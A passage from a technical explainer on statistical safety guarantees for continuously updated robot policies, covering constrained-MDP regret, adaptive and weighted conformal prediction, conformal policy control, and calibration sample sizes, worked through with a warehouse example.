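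Two totals measure an algorithm's performance in this model. Reward regret is the total reward lost compared with the best policy that stays within the limit. Total violation is the amount by which expected costs exceed the limit, summed over all episodes. A typical theorem shows that both totals grow more slowly than the number of episodes, often in proportion to its square root. Regret and violation per episode therefore tend to zero, so on average the algorithm comes close to matching the best permitted policy and staying within the limit.

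The average excess falls slowly because of the square root. If the total violation were exactly √K after K episodes, the average excess would be 1% after 10,000 episodes, which take 20 days in the warehouse. Reducing it to 0.1% would take a million episodes, or about five and a half years. Actual theorems include other factors that can make the wait longer.

How a theorem adds up violations also matters. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) distinguishes a sum in which safe episodes cancel unsafe ones from a stricter sum that counts only the excesses. Suppose the fleet alternates daily between a policy with a 2% violation rate and one with no violations. The expected number of violations is 10 on unsafe days, five above the limit, and zero on safe days, five below it. After 100 days, the total expected excess is zero with cancellation but 250 without it, and the stricter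 total keeps growing in proportion to time.

Many algorithms train the policy to maximise reward minus a penalty for violations, which rises after unsafe episodes and falls after safe ones. The policy takes risks when the penalty is low and becomes cautious when it is high. It can alternate between the two for a long time while the average looks acceptable, because safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) don't consider this behaviour safe in practice. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* gives an algorithm whose regret and violation, measured without such cancellation, both grow roughly in proportion to √K, where K is the number of episodes. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, then proved that a primal-dual algorithm, which updates the policy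 and the penalty together, can also achieve slower-than-linear growth without cancellation. These results considerably strengthen the case for continuous updating, because later good behaviour no longer makes up for earlier harm, but the algorithms still permit violations while the policy is learning.

Drift weakens these guarantees. In *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024), regret grows roughly as √T + C, where C measures how much the environment changes over T episodes. If the environment changes by a similar amount every month, C grows in proportion to time, and the guarantee no longer shows that average regret approaches zero. Adaptive conformal inference has no such term because it can always fall back on a bound of 100. A policy has no equally safe fallback unless the operator provides one, such as leaving the crate for a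 person.

### Use with policies that keep changing

*CAS* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to policies that change at every training step. It trains language models to answer questions by searching for documents. Each answer gets a score that is high when the model assigned a low probability to its own words. Answers that score above an adaptive threshold count as low-confidence and receive half the usual weight in training. The target share of low-confidence answers was 25%. The actual share jumped at the first training step and then settled near the target.

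The smaller of the two models Zhu and colleagues trained answered an average of 40.1% of questions correctly across seven test sets, compared with 38.4% without the adaptive weighting. However, the system counts a low-confidence answer as a miss even if it is correct, so a model that confidently gives false answers could meet the 25% target. Zhu and colleagues also use a smoothed version of the update, based on a weighted average of past misses, but prove the guarantee only for the plain version. Gibbs and Candès had found the two versions behaved almost identically in their own experiments.

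*Coverage You Can Steer* (Brandimarte, Aranjuelo and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison with recalibration. It studies a policy that learns to propose designs for small neural networks that run on devices with little memory. Each design takes substantial resources to train and test, so a filter predicts an upper bound on its quality and discards the design if the bound is too low. As the policy learns, it proposes different designs, so a filter calibrated on early proposals becomes unreliable.

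Across four coverage targets from 70% to 95% on one image-recognition task, the adaptive filter's coverage differed from the target by an average of 0.1 percentage points. The difference was 6.5 points for a filter recalibrated after every 50 tested designs, mostly because its bounds held more often than the target required. Even so, the recalibrated filter wrongly discarded the best design in every run on that task.

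This is good evidence against recalibrating a policy that never stops changing, but weaker evidence against gated releases. Unlike a gate, the recalibrated filter pooled results from all earlier versions of the policy, and the policy kept learning between recalibrations.

The adaptive filter's coverage figure also excludes the designs it discarded, because nobody tested them. In a replay on designs of known quality, with a coverage target of 90%, 9% of the designs the filter discarded on this task were good enough to keep. Similarly, if a warehouse's robots refused every crate with a high predicted bound, the operator would never learn which refusals were unnecessary.

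Adaptive methods can also be slow to recover from a sudden change, because many of their recent scores come from an outdated predictor. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, address this by recomputing the old scores after each new outcome. For each case in a recent window, they calculate what the current predictor would have forecast if it had been trained without that case. For some kinds of regression, a formula gives this forecast without retraining. In a simulation with one abrupt change and a 90% coverage target, the adjusted intervals covered 90.5% of outcomes. The same regression method without the adjustment covered 95.5%, with intervals about 43% wider.

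The long-run guarantee still applies, because the adjustment doesn't change how α_t is updated. But the method works only for predictors that allow this shortcut, which excludes most neural networks. It also corrects only the predictions. After a policy update, engineers can recompute what the new predictor would have forecast for an old crate, but they can't observe how much damage the new policy would have done to it.

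## The case for updates small enough to certify from old data

Engineers can't replay an old crate with a new policy, but they may have old episodes in which the robot did what the new policy would do. If both policies take the same actions at different rates, engineers can estimate the new policy's damage from the old record by giving more weight to episodes whose actions the new policy would take more often.

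A third position builds on this. The operator starts from a policy that already meets the safety limit and allows only changes small enough to check against existing episodes. The policy can then change often, and each version has a guarantee without needing a full new calibration set.

### Reweighting old episodes

Let π₀ be the old policy, π₁ the new one, and ℓ(x, a) the loss from action a in situation x. The new policy's average loss in that situation is

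Σ π₁(a | x) ℓ(x, a) = Σ π₀(a | x) · [π₁(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] · ℓ(x, a),

with both sums running over all actions. The right-hand side only multiplies and divides by π₀(a | x), but this turns it into an average over the old policy's actions, each with a weight w = π₁(a | x) / π₀(a | x). Averaging over situations as well gives the reweighting identity:

E under π₁ of ℓ = E under π₀ of w·ℓ.

The mix of jobs and the way crates break are the same under both policies, so they cancel out of the weight. To calculate it, engineers need to know only how likely each policy was to choose each action.

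In the earlier cornering example, the robot running the old release corners fast in 100 of 1,000 episodes, with 20 misses, and slowly in the other 900, with 9 misses. The successor corners fast in 60% of episodes instead of 10%, so each fast episode gets a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6 and each slow one 0.4/0.9 = 0.44. The weighted number of misses is 20 × 6 + 9 × 0.44 = 124, or 12.4% of the 1,000 episodes, which is the successor's true miss rate.

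Weighted conformal calibration uses the same weights to set a bound. Suppose someone shuffles the n old episodes together with one new episode. If episode i is the new one, the probability density of the whole collection is the product of all n+1 densities under the old policy, multiplied by w_i. That product is the same whichever episode is new, so it cancels:

P(episode i is the new one) = w_i / (w₁ + … + w_{n+1}).

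Under split conformal prediction, the method in the gate, all these probabilities equal 1/(n+1). When the weights are unequal, engineers give each old score its share of the total weight and treat the new episode's unknown score as infinite. They then choose the smallest score q such that the scores up to q hold at least 1 − α of the total weight.

If the new episode's share of the total weight exceeds α, no old score is high enough to serve as the bound. Suppose only 50 old episodes exist, five of them with fast cornering, and α = 0.1. The old weights add up to 50. A robot about to corner fast adds a weight of 6, which is 10.7% of the new total, so its bound has to be the maximum damage of 100.

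### How much old data remains

Unequal weights make a data set less informative. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size equals n if all weights are equal, and 1 if a single episode holds all the weight. In the cornering example, the 1,000 old episodes have an effective sample size of about 265. It would be 996 if the update had raised fast cornering only from 10% to 12%, which is why small updates are attractive.

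However, a robot takes many actions in each episode, and the episode's weight w is the product of the ratios at every step. The chi-squared divergence χ², which is the average of w² under the old policy minus 1, measures how unequal the weights are. Since the weights average 1, the effective sample size of n episodes is roughly n/(1 + χ²).

A divergence of 0.05 per step is modest. For a choice between two equally likely actions, it means changing the probabilities from 50/50 to about 61/39. But over 50 independent steps, the average of w² is 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11.5, so 1,000 old episodes of that length have an effective sample size of only about 87. With 100 steps, it would be about 8. To keep an effective sample size of 500 over 50 steps, the divergence per step would have to stay below about 0.014.

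Eighty-seven effective episodes are too few for the warehouse's 1% limit. Episodes of the new policy have an average weight of 11.5, or 1.1% of the total. If engineers allow for one violation with that weight, the estimate exceeds 1% even if none of the 1,000 old episodes contained a violation.

Capping the largest weights raises the effective sample size but can push coverage below its target. In Mittal and Gupta's robot-arm experiment, 500 calibration points had an effective sample size of only 73. Capping the weights at five raised it to 125, but coverage fell from 90.9% to 83.8%, against a target of 90%. Capped weights represent a different distribution from the one the system will face. Mittal and Gupta prove that the shortfall in coverage is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event.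 Capping increased this distance from 0.9% to 18.7%.

The alternative is to cap the policy itself. The robot then really does behave in the way the smaller weights describe.

### From feedback to policy control

This idea came out of work on machine learning for biology. A model trained on measured proteins proposes new ones, so the training data determine which proteins come next. In *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) formalised this dependence and extended conformal prediction to handle it with any regression model. Their theory covered a single round of design.

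In 2024, Prinster and colleagues extended the single-round method to many rounds, in which each choice can depend on all earlier results. The exact weights take far too long to compute, so their method approximates them using only the last few rounds. In simulated protein design with a neural network, using the last three or four rounds kept coverage on target for all 10 rounds, while standard conformal prediction and the single-round method fell below the target.

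They also tested active learning, in which a model chooses the examples it will learn from next. The new method kept its coverage over 70 steps, whereas adaptive conformal inference lost coverage. This is consistent with the latter's long-run guarantee, which is weak over so few steps. In the protein task, the new method occasionally gave infinitely wide intervals. Limiting how far the model's choices could shift made the intervals finite without losing coverage.

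These methods give a valid bound for a policy chosen in advance. If the bounds are used to choose among many policies, a bad candidate may again pass by luck.

### Conformal policy control, step by step

*Conformal Policy Control*, which Prinster and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. The method starts with a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is at most α. Engineers run π₀, record its actions and losses, and keep some episodes for calibration. They then train an optimised policy π₁ by any method. Each policy must give some probability to every action the other might take, which engineers can ensure by mixing a little of the safe policy into π₁.

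The deployed policy lies between the two. For a cap β, it is

π_β(a | x) ∝ min( π₁(a | x), β·π₀(a | x) ),

where ∝ means that the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. A very small β gives back the safe policy and a very large one gives the optimised policy. Older methods also limit the distance between policies, but the user has to find a suitable limit by trial and error. Here, the user states the tolerated risk α, and the calibration data determine β.

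Suppose each episode involves a single choice between fast and slow cornering, and violations occur in 2% of fast episodes and 0.5% of slow ones. The safe policy corners fast in 10% of episodes and the optimised one in 60%. The operator has 2,000 old episodes from the safe policy, with 4 violations in 200 fast episodes and 9 in 1,800 slow ones.

| Cap β | Share of fast cornering | True violation rate | Estimate with allowance | Effective old episodes |
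|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (safe policy) | 10% | 0.65% | 0.70% | 2,000 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.80% | 0.90% | 1,800 |
| 1.33 | 25% | 0.88% | just under 1% | 1,600 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.00% | 1.16% | 1,246 |
| 6 (optimised policy) | 60% | 1.40% | 1.69% | 529 |

The estimate is the weighted violation rate of the old episodes plus an allowance for the next one. The allowance covers the worst case, in which the next episode has the largest possible weight and ends in a violation. At β = 1.33, for example, the weighted violations add up to 17.5 and the allowance adds 2.5, for a total of 20 out of 2,002.5.

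The search starts at the smallest cap and moves up until the estimate exceeds α, then returns the last cap that passed. With a 1% limit and the caps in the table, it stops at 2 and returns 1.33. The robots may therefore corner fast in 25% of episodes. With unlimited data they could do so in 33%, so the allowance makes the policy somewhat more cautious than necessary.

The program runs the capped policy by rejection sampling. It draws an action from the optimised policy and accepts it with probability min(1, β·π₀/π₁), redrawing after each rejection. At β = 1.33, it accepts every slow action and 22% of the fast ones, or just over half of all draws, so fast actions make up the required 25% of accepted actions. When β is small, it is usually more efficient to draw from the safe policy and accept with probability min(1, π₁/(β·π₀)). With either method, the robot doesn't move until the program has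 accepted an action.

In later rounds, the calibration episodes come from several past policies. The exact weights again take too much computation, so the method treats all past episodes as independent draws from one mixture of those policies, with each policy's share equal to its share of the episodes. The weight is then π_β's probability for an action divided by the mixture's probability for the same action. The operator can therefore use the whole record, including recent episodes in which the robots already behave more like the new policy.

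### Why a higher cap can be safer

An earlier method, conformal risk control, relies on a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. This works for predicted damage because raising a bound never causes a miss. Tightening a cap on the policy isn't guaranteed to reduce the loss, because the cap changes how often the robot takes an action, not how much damage the action does, and the optimised policy's preferred actions may be safer or riskier than the ones they replace.

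For instance, suppose the robots have three ways of moving a crate:

| Action | Safe policy | Optimised policy | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grip | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| Padded grip | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Fast swing | 10% | 40% | 3% |

The safe policy has a violation rate of 0.8%. At β = 1 the rate falls to 0.71%, because the padded grip often replaces the ordinary one. At β = 4, which gives the optimised policy, the fast swing raises the rate to 1.4%.

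Risk can also rise and then fall as β increases, so a search that stops at the first failure may miss a less conservative policy that would have been safe. But stopping there prevents the search from skipping failing caps to reach one that passed by luck.

Searching in this order isn't enough to keep the expected loss at α. For the related case in which the setting changes the loss and not the policy, Prinster et al. construct an example in which the same kind of search gives an expected loss of 1.5α. Their theorem for policies therefore includes an extra term:

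expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α)·ε.

B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration episode is replaced by another. The proof also requires the policy to change smoothly with β. The cap ensures this, because doubling β changes the probability of any action by at most a factor of two.

The extra term matters for strict limits. For violations, B = 1, so with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.01 the guarantee is about 2%, twice the intended limit. Rare violations can also make β unstable. If the 2,000 episodes had included three violations with fast cornering instead of four, a cap of 2 would have passed. The average effect is smaller than this example suggests, because most episodes have no violation and replacing one of those hardly changes β.

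### Three experiments

The medical experiment tested the search procedure on a fixed language model, so no policy changed. Another model had split GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to nearly 5,000 medical questions into individual claims. A filter removed claims below a confidence threshold, and the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. This loss isn't monotone in the threshold, because a stricter filter may remove a larger share of the true claims than of the false ones.

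Prinster et al. calibrated on 70% of the questions and tested on the rest, using 25 random splits. At all 20 target levels, from 0.5% to 10%, the average share of false claims stayed at or below the target. The filter kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more.

The active-learning experiment did change the policy. It started with 48 records and added 10 more, one at a time, favoring those for which the model's predictions were most uncertain. The three data sets covered robot arm movements, noise from aircraft wing sections and the use of medical care. None included a safety constraint, so the experiment added an artificial one that made unusual records more likely to count as violations. The method kept violations at the 20% target while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without risk control.

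The biomolecular design experiment used a synthetic test function that imitates the difficulties of designing proteins. Each design was a sequence of 32 symbols, each drawn from a vocabulary of 32, and some sequences were infeasible, like proteins that a laboratory can't produce. The safe policy was a language model with 14 million parameters, trained on improvements found by a genetic algorithm. Further training then optimised it over 20 rounds.

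Without risk control, the share of infeasible designs quickly rose above 80%. The cap kept that share under control while the designs continued to improve. With tolerances above 60%, the controlled policies slightly outperformed the uncontrolled one, probably because they wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible designs. In a supplementary test on a two-dimensional optimisation problem, with a tolerance of 40%, rewards were also as good as or better than those without control.

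So a limit on risk need not slow learning, at least when violations produce little useful information. But the tests that changed a policy allowed violation rates of 20% or more, far above the warehouse's 1%. At 1%, calibration depends on a handful of violations, and avoiding wasted attempts would probably help much less because few attempts fail.

### What the method depends on

Calculating the weights requires the probability of each action under both policies. Language models provide this, but many robot policies don't. If a policy always gives the same command in the same situation, even a slightly updated policy may give a command that the old one would never have given, and the old data won't include the result. Developers can make the policy partly random, though some random actions may be worse.

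They can also estimate the weights, as Mittal and Gupta did by training a classifier to distinguish old situations and actions from new ones. This worked well in their experiment, but the classifier needed only one feature, the size of the movement, because it fully determined the shift. Ratios between policies with many possible actions are much harder to estimate, and errors in them weaken the guarantee. The mixture used in later rounds is also an approximation, while the theorem for conformal policy control assumes exact weights.

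The method is also harder to apply to long episodes. A robot that decides each movement after seeing the result of the last one can't reject a whole episode in advance, the way a program can reject a complete protein sequence before anyone makes the protein. Capping each step separately lets the ratios multiply, as in the 50-step example. The method therefore suits robots that plan a complete path before moving, or updates that change only a few decisions per episode.

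The environment must also stay the same. If heavier stock arrives, old episodes with light crates can't show how heavier crates break. Reweighting can correct for a different mix of familiar jobs if the old record includes enough of each, but it can't correct for a change in the damage an action causes. Prinster et al. recommend monitoring for changes in the mix of situations and recalibrating when necessary.

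The operator also has to supply the first safe policy. Any existing policy will do if its expected loss is at most α, but at a 1% limit the operator needs good evidence that it meets this condition. In the warehouse, the natural choice is a release that has passed the gate. Certifying small updates would then reduce the number of full gates, but the operator would still need the first one.

Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only expected loss. Like marginal coverage, it provides no high-confidence bound for the particular version in use and no separate bound for glass. Seldonian algorithms do provide a high-confidence guarantee, but they are usually more cautious.

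Finally, many small updates can add up to a large one. Conformal policy control can measure each new policy against either the original safe policy or the previous capped one. Using the original policy limits the total change but may eventually prevent useful improvements, while using the previous one limits only the size of each step. If weekly updates each raise the share of fast cornering by a fifth, the share grows from 10% to 62% in ten weeks, even though 1,000 old episodes still give an effective sample size of 996 for the first update. Engineers can test each step on new outcomes from recent behaviour, but small errors in those tests can still allow a gradual decline over many approvals.

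## Does a long-run average protect enough?

Continuous updating usually guarantees only a long-run average, which can look fine even when a fleet does badly for a whole day or with one kind of crate. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm involved and on how much better the alternative is, since a per-release guarantee is also an average.

### What an average permits

Suppose the fleet runs for 99 days without a violation, damages all 500 crates beyond the limit on day 100, and repeats this cycle indefinitely. Each cycle has 500 violations in 50,000 episodes, which is exactly 1%. Because the bad day comes last in each cycle, the running average never rises above 1%, so an operator who checks only that average sees no breach, even on day 100.

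With predicted bounds, a program can meet the target without looking at the crates. It gives 99 crates a bound of 100, which can't fail, and the next crate a bound below zero, which must fail. After every hundred crates, its coverage is exactly 99%. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) calls this "cheating". *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses such a program as a baseline to check what one can learn from coverage figures.

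Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, distinguish how far average coverage is from the target from how far coverage is from the target at each moment, on average. The cheating program's average coverage matches the 99% target, but its coverage is one percentage point too high on 99 crates and 99 points too low on the hundredth, so the average gap is 1.98 points. With a 90% target, the average gap would be 18 points. Liang and colleagues prove that small gaps at each moment imply an accurate long-run average, but not the reverse.

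Real methods usually guarantee more than a long-run average. If outcomes were immediate, adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.005 would allow at most 207 misses in any 500 episodes, and the capped speed controller described earlier would allow at most 26 violations. But with the two-day inspection delay, a whole day of violations could pass before either method reacted.

### When the timing and location of harm matter

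A long-run average is the right measure for small, reversible harms that add up. If a violation means a crushed carton that the operator replaces from stock, 500 violations in one day cost about as much as five a day for 100 days.

An injury is different, because later caution can't reverse it. Müller and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that hits a wall in one episode and drives too cautiously in the next. Their stricter total doesn't let cautious episodes cancel out violations, but it still allows violations to cluster. A total excess of 100 violations over 10,000 episodes would satisfy a square-root guarantee even if all 100 happened on the same day. If those crates held a hospital's supply of one medicine, losing them together would be far worse than losing one every few days.

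Harm can also be concentrated in one group. If 1% of crates hold medicine, the fleet could damage every one of them and still meet a 1% limit on average damage. Bastani and colleagues' method controls coverage separately for groups that the user names in advance, which may overlap. It also controls coverage separately for each range of the score threshold behind the bound. This rules out the cheating program, whose highest bounds always hold and whose lowest never do.

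The method works on arbitrary sequences, but its guarantees are weak for small groups. The permitted error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of episodes in a group with similar thresholds. If one crate in seven holds glass, the fleet moves about 2,100 glass crates a month. Even if they all had similar thresholds, the permitted error would be about two percentage points, ignoring constant factors, which is too large to distinguish a 1% miss rate from 3%.

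### Shorter windows

One response is to control the average over every window of a chosen length. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, run several copies of adaptive conformal inference at once, each with a different step size. Their method combines the copies' working miss rates, giving more weight to copies that have done well recently. It also keeps a little weight on every copy, so that one with a large step size can gain weight quickly after a sudden change.

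For any window of the chosen length, the theorem bounds the average squared distance between the working miss rate and the ideal one, which would give exactly the target coverage. The bound falls as the window gets longer and rises with the amount of drift inside it. Translating it into a bound on coverage also requires assuming that every part of the outcome range has some probability and that coverage changes smoothly with the working miss rate.

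Gibbs and Candès tuned the method for windows of 500 steps, which is one day in the warehouse. At that length, the theorem's limit on the coverage gap is above 100 percentage points, even without drift. The theorem describes how the error behaves as windows grow, but it doesn't guarantee coverage over a single day.

The simulations are more encouraging. The method increased its step size when the environment's jumps grew larger and reduced it again when they became small. Another method, which weighted all past performance similarly, reacted late and never reduced its step size. The method of Bastani and colleagues failed to follow the jumps. Both of these methods did slightly better on stable data.

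Faster adaptation can somewhat reduce long-run accuracy. Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run average reaches its target if the method gradually gives more weight to old data, but they advise against this when the rate of drift may vary. Without this gradual shift, the average can settle slightly off target, though they found the difference too small to matter in practice.

### Smaller steps

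Another response is to make the corrections smaller over time. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, adjust the score threshold q directly:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η_t(m_t − α).

As before, m_t is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The step size η_t shrinks slightly faster than 1/√t. If scores lie between 0 and B, the miss rate over the first T episodes differs from α by at most (B + η₁)/(η_T T), whatever the data. If the episodes are independent draws from one distribution, the coverage at each step, not just the average, approaches the target.

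This stronger result holds only if the score distribution is continuous and has a single correct threshold. If engineers keep retraining the predictor, its scores must also converge. A continuously updated policy breaks the main assumption, because each update to the robots' behaviour can change the distribution of damage.

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared shrinking steps with a fixed step, targeting 90% coverage, on electricity demand in New South Wales and on a shuffled set of photographs. Coverage at each moment stayed close to 90% with shrinking steps but oscillated with the fixed step. Yet the average over the last 1,000 predictions was steadier with the fixed step. After several misses in a row, which can happen by chance, the fixed-step method issued a very wide interval to ensure the next prediction succeeded. An operator watching only the recent average would therefore have preferred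 the less reliable method.

Steps that shrink over time weaken the protection against drift. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 100 and the step size is 100/t^0.6. The theorem then guarantees a gap of at most one percentage point only after about 566,000 episodes, or three years, compared with 40 days for the fixed step of 0.005 considered earlier. If heavier stock requires a bound 20 score points higher, reaching it takes at least nine misses when the change comes after one day of operation, and at least 65 when it comes after a month.

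Engineers can return to larger steps when they suspect drift. The long-run guarantee still holds if these resets become rare enough relative to the number of episodes and the steps don't shrink too quickly between resets.

### Per-release guarantees are averages too

Defenders of continuous updating can point out that a per-release guarantee has some of the same weaknesses. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) notes that such a guarantee is also only an average, so a program could meet it by giving a random 99% of crates a bound of 100 and the rest a bound below zero. The guarantee also doesn't control which crates the misses fall on, as the earlier glass example showed.

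Freezing protects against clustering while conditions stay the same. If each episode independently has a 1% chance of a violation, the fleet will have 15 or more violations on only about one day in 5,000, and a day with 500 is practically impossible.

Under drift, a per-release guarantee can stop protecting users, and it includes no way to detect this. In the stock-market experiment by Gibbs and Candès, only the adaptive bounds remained reliable for Fannie Mae in 2008. A long-run guarantee is weak, but it still applies when the assumptions behind a per-release guarantee fail.

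Liang and colleagues propose a method that combines features of both regimes. It keeps a score threshold fixed for a round of episodes, then recalibrates on that round and makes the next one three times as long. During each round, it compares the number of misses with the expected number over every stretch ending at the latest episode. Checking only from the start of the round could overlook drift, because too many misses in one week and too few in the next would cancel out. If the number of misses in any stretch is too far from the expected number, the method returns to short rounds.

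If episodes are independent, the predictor is trained on separate data and there are N sudden changes, the sum of the coverage gaps grows roughly as √((N + 1)T). No method that sets its threshold from past scores can achieve a better rate, apart from logarithmic factors. But the alarm in the proof is so insensitive that, in the round that starts on day 20, it would take more than 12 days to sound even if every bound failed. An operator would need a more sensitive alarm, which the theorem does not cover.

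### The price of a tight average

An operator might want both accurate bounds under stable conditions and a long-run guarantee in case of drift. Gui and colleagues prove how far the two are compatible. Let E_T be the surplus of misses after T episodes, which is the number of misses minus αT. They require

|E_T| / T ≤ κT^(−β)

for every T and every possible sequence of data. The exponent β, between 0 and 1, determines how fast the gap must shrink, and κ is a constant of at least 1/2. The permitted surplus is therefore κT^(1−β). If β = 1, it stays at κ however long the fleet runs.

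Even perfect calibration breaks a tight constraint. Suppose a bound has exactly 1 − α coverage in each episode, given everything that happened before. Its misses then behave like independent tosses of a biased coin, and the surplus has a standard deviation of √(α(1−α)T). For α = 0.01 and κ = 1, the figures are:

| | 15,000 episodes (30 days) | 1,000,000 episodes (5.5 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the surplus under perfect calibration | 12 | 99 |
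| Permitted surplus, β = 0.3 | 838 | 15,849 |
| Permitted surplus, β = 0.5 | 122 | 1,000 |
| Permitted surplus, β = 0.7 | 18 | 63 |
| Permitted surplus, β = 1 | 1 | 1 |

With β = 0.7, a perfectly calibrated bound has about a one-in-seven chance of being outside the limit at the end of the first month. After a million episodes, it is more likely than not to be outside it. A method that must obey the constraint therefore has to depart from perfect calibration repeatedly.

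Gui and colleagues count these departures by dividing the record into blocks of roughly T^(2−2β) episodes. Within a block, chance changes the surplus of a perfectly calibrated bound by about the square root of the block's length, or T^(1−β). The constraint allows the surplus to change only by an amount of the same order. If the blocks are longer by a suitable constant factor, any method that obeys the constraint must differ from the perfect bound in about T^(1−β) episodes per block. There are about T^(2β−1) blocks, so the method must differ in about T^β episodes in total.

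The method also has to learn the right threshold from data. After t episodes, the coverage of split conformal prediction is typically off by about 1/√t, and these errors add up to about √T. No method can improve on that rate for every distribution. The larger of the two costs dominates, so the lowest cost that any method can guarantee, called the minimax cost, grows as

T^max(1/2, β).

A mismatch is an episode in which only one of the two bounds holds, the method's or the perfect one. The episodes are independent draws from one distribution, though the method must obey the constraint on any data. Up to β = 1/2, the constraint doesn't change how fast the expected number of mismatches grows. Above 1/2, the permitted surplus grows more slowly than chance fluctuations, and the expected number of mismatches rises with β.

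Adaptive conformal inference has a higher loss than this minimum. It can satisfy the constraint with steps proportional to t^(−(1−β)), but every outcome still moves its threshold. If the score's density has positive upper and lower bounds, the threshold fluctuates around the correct value by about the square root of the step size. These fluctuations add up to a loss of T^((1+β)/2), which is higher than the minimax loss for every β strictly between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, the loss over a million episodes is about 31,600, compared with a minimax loss of 1,000, ignoring constants.

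### Intervening only at the limit

Gui and colleagues achieve the minimax rate by leaving split conformal prediction alone until the constraint is about to break. In the warehouse, their rule would work as follows before each episode:

- If another miss would push the surplus above its upper limit, the program sets the bound to 100, so that a miss is impossible.
- If another success would push the surplus below its lower limit, the program sets the bound below zero, so that a miss is certain.
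- In all other cases, it uses the ordinary calibrated bound.

The program keeps calibrating on every score, including those from episodes in which it replaced the bound. If the bound is perfectly calibrated, the expected number of replacements stays finite however long the fleet runs when β is below 1/2, but keeps growing when β is 1/2 or more.

In 500 simulated runs of 250,000 steps each, with a 90% coverage target, the rule satisfied the constraint throughout. With β = 0.3, the interventions added almost nothing to the cost of ordinary split conformal prediction. With β = 0.5 and 0.7, their cost grew at about the predicted rates. Adaptive conformal inference, which has the same long-run guarantee, accumulated errors faster at all three settings, even though it started at the correct threshold.

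A warehouse operator worries only about having too many misses, so deliberately causing them makes little sense. An extension of the theorem allows different limits on surplus misses and surplus successes, with the looser limit determining the rate. The operator can therefore cap the surplus of misses at one, place no limit on the surplus of successes, and still keep the cost at about √T. However, many crates would initially get a useless bound. With α = 0.01, the program would replace even a perfectly calibrated bound with 100 for roughly 6% of crates in the first month, and for less than 1% over the first million episodes.

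This means an operator can add a loose long-run safeguard to the calibrated bound of a frozen release without worsening the rate at which errors accumulate. A tight limit on both sides, however, disturbs coverage even when nothing has changed. A very accurate long-run average is therefore a poor reason to prefer continuous updating if the operator needs a reliable bound for each crate.

The rule needs each outcome before the next episode, so the inspection delay weakens its guarantee too. Under drift, the long-run constraint still holds, but the calibrated bound may be out of date. The program may then meet the constraint mainly by issuing useless bounds. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep bounds informative in that case.

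The theorem also concerns prediction sets built from a fixed score, not a policy whose actions change the data it later receives. For violations, the closest equivalent of a bound of 100 is leaving the crate for a person. An operator could require this whenever the surplus of violations reached its limit, but the theorem doesn't show how much less useful work the robots would do.

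## How many new episodes each release needs

Every candidate that enters the gate needs its own new episodes, and the number depends mostly on what the operator wants to claim. Nine episodes are enough for a valid bound with a 90% target, but showing that violations happen in fewer than one episode in a thousand takes about 3,000 episodes with no violations. The warehouse can supply 500 supervised episodes for each weekly candidate, which is plenty for the bound but barely enough for the 1% limit.

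### The predicted bound

The gate's bound uses the k-th smallest calibration score, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Such a score exists only if

n ≥ 1/α − 1,

which is 9 episodes for a 90% target, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. At these minimum sizes, the highest calibration score sets the bound, so one unusual crate can make it very high.

Angelopoulos and colleagues derive how far the coverage from a single calibration set can differ from the target, which holds only on average. Let F(s) be the probability that a new score is at most s. The coverage the operator actually gets is then F(q), where q is the k-th smallest calibration score. If the episodes are independent and there are no ties, F turns the n scores into independent draws spread evenly between 0 and 1. The k-th smallest of n such draws follows a Beta distribution:

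coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

The formula depends only on n and α, so engineers can calculate the spread before running any episodes. The table shows the range that contains the middle 90% of calibration sets.

| Calibration episodes | Standard deviation, 90% target | Coverage obtained, 90% target | Coverage obtained, 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 84.8% to 94.5% | 97.0% to 99.9% |
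| 500 | 1.3 points | 87.7% to 92.1% | 98.2% to 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 88.4% to 91.5% | 98.4% to 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 89.5% to 90.5% | 98.8% to 99.2% |

Halving the spread in coverage takes about four times as many episodes. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 as a rough guideline for most purposes. Marques F. (2023) calculated in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* that, with a 90% target, 90 episodes give a 90% probability that coverage is within five percentage points of the target. Getting within one point with the same probability takes 2,429 episodes, and getting within half a point takes 9,733.

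An operator with only 500 episodes can raise the bound instead of collecting more. To be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage, engineers would use the 462nd smallest score rather than the 451st. They can also choose the confidence level first and solve for n, as *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does.

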